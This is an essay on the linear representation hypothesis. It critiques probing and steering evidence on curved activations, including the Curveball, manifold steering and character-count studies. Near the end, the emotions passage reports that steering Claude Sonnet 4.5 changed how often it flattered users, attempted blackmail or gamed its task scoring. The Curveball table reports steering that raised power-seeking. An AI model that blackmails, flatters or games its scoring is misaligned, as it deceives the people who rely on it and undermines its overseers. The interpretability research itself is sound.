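In the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Victor Veitch called the hypothesis "widely believed folk wisdom" and said that researchers have studied at least three different things under that name. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2024) connects formal definitions of the idea to reading concepts from a model and to changing its behavior. It also proposes a way of measuring angles that unifies these senses. This measure stretches some directions of activation space relative to others. The stretching would change R on a bent set, but an exact R of 1 would remain 1 because straight lines stay straight.

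The table separates four claims and gives the evidence that would count against each one directly.

| Claim | What it predicts | Direct evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear reading | a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates gives the concept's value | the best weighted sum predicts the value poorly |
| Linear steering | adding a fixed vector changes behavior as intended | the vector does nothing, or something else |
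| Additive features | an activation is a sum of a few features out of many | one feature's contribution changes when the others do |
| One-dimensional features | each feature has one fixed direction and varies only in strength | a feature needs several directions and doesn't split into simpler features |

*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) states the usual additive claim, that a layer represents a set of features as a weighted sum of vectors. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues write that the hypothesis has historically combined this claim with the claim that features are one-dimensional. They dispute only the claim about one-dimensionality.

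In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah acknowledged that an earlier definition he had worked on conflated these two claims. He now calls a representation linear if its features combine by addition and the length of a feature's vector corresponds to the feature's intensity. A feature can meet both conditions and still have several dimensions.

Modell and colleagues write this wider version as

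activation = Σ ρ_f v_f,

where the sum runs over the features present in the input. The number ρ_f is the strength of feature f, and v_f is a vector of length one inside a subspace reserved for that feature. The vector can vary with the input, so it may trace a curve within its subspace. The older hypothesis is the special case in which v_f never changes.

The wider version rules out little unless the subspaces are small, because the formula would fit any data if one feature could use the whole activation space. Engels and colleagues therefore require many low-dimensional features, with only a few active at once, in nearly perpendicular subspaces.

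### Reading a concept from a curve

The points (z, z²), for z from −1 to 1, form a piece of a parabola. Its length is √5 + ½ ln(2 + √5), or about 2.96, and its ends are 2 apart, so R, the ratio of these distances, is about 1.48. A linear probe, which predicts a value from a weighted sum of coordinates, can still recover z exactly everywhere on the curve, because the first coordinate is z.

The bend also lets a linear probe recover more functions of z. If the points lay on a straight line, a weighted sum of their coordinates could only rise or fall steadily with z. On the parabola, the second coordinate also shows how far z is from zero in either direction. Modell and colleagues argue more generally that a curve through p + 2 dimensions can let linear projections compute any polynomial of order p in the quantity it represents. They suggest this may be why models' representations bend, since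 much of the computation between layers is linear.

The character counts studied in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* are a real example. A linear probe after the first layer of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku explains 98.5% of the variance in the count (R² = 0.985). But the average activations for the 150 possible counts follow the rippling curve described earlier, and it takes six principal components to capture 95% of their variance. The probe's success is evidence that the count can be read linearly, but it doesn't show that the model represents the count along a single direction.

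Conversely, an R of 1 doesn't guarantee that a probe can read a concept. Suppose activations fill a flat square, with x and y each running from −1 to 1. The square is convex, so R is 1 for every pair of points. The concept "exactly one of x and y is positive", which is the exclusive-or of two simpler concepts, holds in two diagonally opposite quarters of the square. A straight boundary can classify at most two thirds of the square correctly, compared with half for random guessing.

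A linear probe can fail to read a concept even when the activations lie on a straight line. Suppose a model stores two digits, *a* and *b*, at the position *a* + *b*/10. The 100 possible values are evenly spaced along a line, so R is 1. A linear probe predicts *a* well but explains only about 1% of the variance in *b*, because *b* goes from 0 to 9 and starts again each time *a* increases.

Csordás, Potts, Manning and Geiger found a code of this general kind in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences Using Non-Linear Representations* (2024). They trained small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, to repeat a list of tokens. The smallest networks stored the token at each position at its own order of magnitude instead of in its own direction, while larger networks learned linear codes. The evidence came from using interventions to predict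 and change the stored tokens. The magnitude-based code is a stronger counterexample to linear features than a bent curve, and measuring R could miss it completely.

### Adding features together

Additive features can produce an R above 1, as in the earlier example, where two perpendicular concepts that never occur together form a corner. Sparse features, which are absent from most inputs, create many such corners, so if the additive claim is true, R will exceed 1 for some pairs.

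Features with several dimensions give another example. Suppose a model represents weekdays on one circle and months on another, in two planes that share no direction, and adds the two vectors when a prompt mentions both. If points covered each circle without gaps, the sums would form the flat torus described earlier. Two points on opposite sides of both circles would have an R of 1.57, even though every activation was an exact sum of two features.

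R can fail to detect a circle when the feature's intensity varies. On Olah's account, a feature at zero intensity contributes nothing, so the circle shrinks to a point as its intensity falls. If a sample contains every intensity from zero to full strength, the activations fill a disk. A disk is flat and convex, so R is 1 for every pair. Scaling the vectors to length one turns the disk back into a circle, with an R of up to 1.57. Whether R reveals the concept's circular shape therefore depends on how the analyst sampled and scaled the data.

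### One direction per feature

R comes closest to testing the claim that features are one-dimensional. If an analyst has isolated a single feature with a fixed direction, its activations lie on a line and R is 1. An R that stays above 1 after accounting for noise would count against the claim. Isolating the feature is the difficult part, because a sample in which two one-dimensional features vary can also have an R above 1.

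Engels and colleagues instead test whether a feature with several dimensions splits into simpler ones. They call the feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift, its coordinates separate into statistically independent parts or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might be an example of independent parts, and dog breeds might be an example of parts that are never active together.

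Irreducibility under this definition doesn't correspond to an R above 1. Two perpendicular rays are reducible, but some pairs of points on them have an R above 1. A disk of evenly spread points has an R of 1 but is irreducible, because a point with a large x coordinate must have a small y coordinate.

To find candidate features with several dimensions, Engels and colleagues grouped sparse autoencoder components that point in similar directions. In GPT-2 they found days, months and years arranged in order around circles. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively, out of 1,000 by irreducibility score. Engels and colleagues don't know why they found so few interpretable features of this kind.

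The days of the week clustered at the corners of a seven-sided shape, with nothing between them. This contradicts the claim that a single direction represents the days, whether or not a smooth curve joins the corners, so refuting that claim requires neither a neighbor graph nor a curve length.

### How far a straight line strays

Curvature matters more for interpolation, which means moving in a straight line from one activation to another. The midpoint between the ends of the parabola is (0, 1), but the activation for z = 0 is (0, 0). The midpoint is 0.87 away from the nearest point on the curve.

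An exact R limits this error. If two activations are a distance c apart, every point on the line between them is within

(c/2) √(R² − 1)

of the shortest path along the manifold. This follows because no point on that path can have distances to the two ends that add up to more than the path's length, which confines the path to an ellipse around the line (or its higher-dimensional equivalent). At R = 1.05, the straight line is never more than 0.16c from the path.

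A large R doesn't imply that the path strays far from the line. A path that zigzags at 60 degrees to the line has an R of 2, even if it never moves more than a thousandth of c away. The rippling curves in language models may partly behave like this.

Leaving the manifold doesn't always cause wrong behavior. Suppose an analyst starts at z = 0 on the parabola and adds the vector (1, 0) to raise z to 1. The result, (1, 0), is 0.54 from the nearest point on the curve. If later layers use only the first coordinate, they receive the intended value. If they also use the second, they receive 0 instead of the 1 that a real activation would have there. Finding out which coordinates the later layers use requires an experiment on the model.

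### Does better nonlinear steering prove curvature?

*Curveball Steering* compared a nonlinear way of changing a model's behavior with a linear one. The linear method adds a multiple of the difference between the average activations for two kinds of response. The nonlinear method uses polynomial kernel principal component analysis to map each activation into new coordinates that include products of the original ones. It then takes a fixed step in those coordinates, maps the result approximately back, and restores the part of the activation that the mapping left out.

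Raval and colleagues tested both methods on two small models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct. The first four rows give the increase, in percentage points, in the probability of choosing an answer that shows the behavior. The last four give the increase in a score out of 100 that another language model assigned to free-form responses.

| Behavior or trait | Llama, Curveball | Llama, linear | Phi, Curveball | Phi, linear |
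|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humor | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |

Curveball did better than linear steering in 10 of the 16 comparisons, did worse in five, and tied in one. Its gains were mostly in the multiple-choice behaviors. On Llama, linear steering did better on three of the four free-form traits, by a wide margin for rudeness. The results suggest that Curveball is useful for some behaviors, but they don't support the abstract's claim that it "consistently outperforms" linear steering.

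Linear steering barely changed Phi's multiple-choice answers but raised its trait scores by 61 to 90 points. So linear steering can work on Phi, and its weak effect on the multiple-choice answers may come from the particular vectors used there.

Raval and colleagues also looked into what explained Curveball's gains, mainly by studying corrigibility in the Llama model. When they divided the activations into clusters, the best linear direction differed between clusters. Curveball also varied its step size across activations, while linear steering used a single size.

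Both advantages could exist without curvature. Suppose the prompts form two flat clusters of equal size, one that needs to move by (1, 0) and one that needs to move by (0, 1). The average vector, (0.5, 0.5), gives every prompt half the change it needs and an equal change it doesn't need. A nonlinear method can learn a different step for each cluster and do better, even though the clusters are flat. A useful control would be linear steering with a separate vector and step size for each cluster. If that matched Curveball, clusters would be enough to explain the gains.

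The experiment on artificial spheres is better evidence that Curveball can benefit from curvature. Its advantage over linear steering grew as the spheres became smaller, and so more curved. At high curvature, its results strayed about a third as far from the data as those of linear steering. The experiment doesn't show that curvature produced the advantage in the language models.

### Curves fitted through labeled averages

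*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (May 2026) fits curves to activations and to output probabilities in most of its tasks, and two-dimensional surfaces in the grid and cylinder tasks. Each curve passes through the average for each concept in a known order. The researchers correlated distances along the output curve with distances between activations, measured both along the activation curve and in a straight line.

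| Task | Along the fitted curve or surface | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |
| Grid learned from the prompt | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Cylinder learned from the prompt | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Mountain Car | 0.99 | 0.06 |

The most striking contrast, 0.99 against 0.06, comes from a small network trained on Mountain Car, not from a language model. Mountain Car is a simulated control problem in which a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley. The researchers trained the network to predict the next video frame, then used its image encoder's activations, each made up of 64 numbers, to study how the encoder represents the car's position.

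The "behavior" in this task is itself computed from the activations. The researchers measured how far an activation was from the average activation for each position and converted those distances into probabilities for the positions. Close agreement between the two curves is therefore much less surprising than agreement between activations and a model's actual predictions would be.

The correlation is only 0.06 mostly because it compares straight-line distances in one space with distances along a path in the other. The encoder gives similar activations to the car at the wall and at the goal, which are at opposite ends of its range, so the activation curve almost closes into a loop. The straight-line distance between these positions is small, while the distance along the curve is large. The output curve closes too, so straight-line distances between outputs would also be small for these positions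 and would probably match straight-line distances between activations much better.

The fitting procedure can raise the language-model correlations even though they use real output probabilities. Suppose the averages for all 91 ages were equally far apart in both spaces, like the weekdays in the earlier example. The straight-line distances would then carry no information, but if curves were drawn through the averages in order of age, the path lengths in the two spaces would still correlate almost perfectly. A correlation of 0.999 is therefore weak evidence of curvature unless the same procedure gives a lower value when the ages are in a random order.

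### Following the curve inside the model

The researchers tested the fitted curves more directly by replacing Llama 3.1 8B's activation with each of 50 points along a path between two concepts and recording the model's outputs. They did this for every pair of concepts. Going from Monday to Friday along the fitted curve moved the model's answer smoothly through the days in between. Along the straight line, the probability jumped between days that aren't neighbors, and some of it went to unrelated words.

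On the weekdays task, outputs strayed from the output curve by an average of 0.34 along fitted paths and 0.93 along straight ones. On ages, the averages were 5.21 and 13.49. Across the four tasks (weekdays, months, letters and ages), outputs strayed about 2.8 times as far along straight paths as along fitted ones.

This is good evidence that straight-line interpolation can produce unnatural outputs. It's weaker evidence for a smooth curve, because the fitted path passes through or near the average activations for Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, and a chain of straight segments joining those averages might work just as well. The straight line and the curve also have essentially the same endpoints, so the test has little bearing on an analyst who only wants to turn one answer into another.

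A reverse test depends less on the fitted activation curve. The researchers chose a path along the output curve, then searched for activations that would make the model produce it. The resulting paths resembled the fitted activation curve more than straight lines did, scoring 0.77 versus 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 versus 0.24 for ages, where 1 is a perfect match. The search covered only 32 principal components.

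*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* reports less consistent results on the same four language tasks. Its method uses the model's outputs to learn a measure of distance instead of fitting a curve through labeled averages. Its paths produced more natural outputs than both straight lines and fitted curves for weekdays and months, but not for letters and ages. Because its data are finite and clustered, the paper doesn't claim that a true smooth manifold exists, only that a smooth approximation is useful for steering.

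### Evidence that needs no distances

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the weekday and month circles to answer questions such as "Two days from Monday is". They fitted a linear map from the top five principal components to a circle, moved the activation to another day's position on that circle, and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day.

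A circle can also exist without being useful for the task, so the shape of a set of activations doesn't by itself show what the model does with them. GPT-2 has circular representations of days and months, but it answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions correctly. Mistral answered 31 and 125 correctly.

When Mistral's activation was moved to points inside and outside the weekday circle, its answer depended on the angle, so the model could still interpret points well away from any real activation. This seems hard to reconcile with the jumps in Llama 3.1 8B's answers along straight lines. A straight line between two days on the circle crosses the angles of the days between them in order, so if a model used only the angle, its answers would pass through those days smoothly.

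The models and layers differ, which may explain the discrepancy. The curve may also bend through more than two dimensions. Modell and colleagues plotted Mistral's weekdays and months in three dimensions and found structure that a two-dimensional plot had hidden. A straight line could then leave the curve in directions that affect the model's output, even if it looks harmless when projected onto the plane of the circle.

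The character-counting study has similar evidence from interventions. Removing the six-dimensional subspace that holds the count greatly affected the model's predictions only when the next token was a line break. Replacing the activation within that subspace with the average for a different count changed where the model broke the line.

The swap is a vector addition that subtracts the average for the old count and adds the average for the new one. If the counts lay evenly on a straight line, the same vector would add ten characters from any starting count, but on a curve the required vector depends on the starting count. Curvature therefore limits the use of one fixed steering vector, but not the use of vector addition in general.

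The model's calculations on the curve are also largely linear. Attention heads, the parts of the model that compare tokens, detect the end of a line by rotating the curve for the current character count to line up with the curve for the line's width. Rotation is a linear operation, and it would be impossible if the model represented the count in only one dimension. The model later represents the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. When these two representations are added, a flat boundary predicts line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

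T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* uses the same set-up with openly available models. It also finds components that respond most strongly at particular positions in a line, and their responses show no simple linear trend.

### How defenders reply

Olah argues that multidimensional features would require little change to most interpretability work. Each point on a feature's curve defines a ray from the origin, along which the meaning, such as "Tuesday", stays fixed while its intensity varies. A probe for Tuesday, or a steering vector that makes a model more likely to answer "Tuesday", can still use a single direction. On this view, successful probes and steering vectors are evidence that features add and scale, whatever their dimension. Olah is less sure of the definitions and expects them to change.

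Engels and colleagues largely agree. They call their circles linear because each lies in a low-dimensional subspace, and nonlinear only because that subspace has more than one dimension. In *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a company post about the fitted-curve experiments, Goodfire also accepts that adding a vector works when a concept lies on a straight line. Those experiments covered concepts with a known order or layout, and the researchers leave less orderly ones, such as refusal and flattery, to future work.

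Recent work on emotions gives defenders of the hypothesis some of their best examples. Choi and Weber describe a study by Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) that identified linear representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Steering with them affected how often the model flattered users, attempted blackmail or gamed the scoring of its tasks. Sun and colleagues (2026) found a two-dimensional subspace for emotions, with one axis for pleasantness and one for intensity. Steering along those axes changed how often models refused requests or flattered users.

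Choi and Weber also shifted the emotional tone of generated text by steering models along linear emotion directions. But their maps show emotions in a V shape, and they think a purely linear account does not fully explain the structure. These findings are compatible because a V-shaped set can lie in a flat subspace whose directions still control behavior.

A failure of addition would do more damage to the hypothesis. Olah writes that if features don't add and scale, "it's back to the drawing board". Researchers can test addition without measuring any curve. If weekday and language are separate features, then for prompts that are otherwise the same,

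x(Monday, French) − x(Monday, English) = x(Friday, French) − x(Friday, English),

where x is the activation. The weekdays can lie on a curve of any shape, because their positions cancel on each side. The test should use activations from before any normalization step, since normalization rescales the sum. If the two sides differed by much more than the variation between paraphrases, the language feature would depend on the day, which would contradict the additive claim even if every R in the data were 1.
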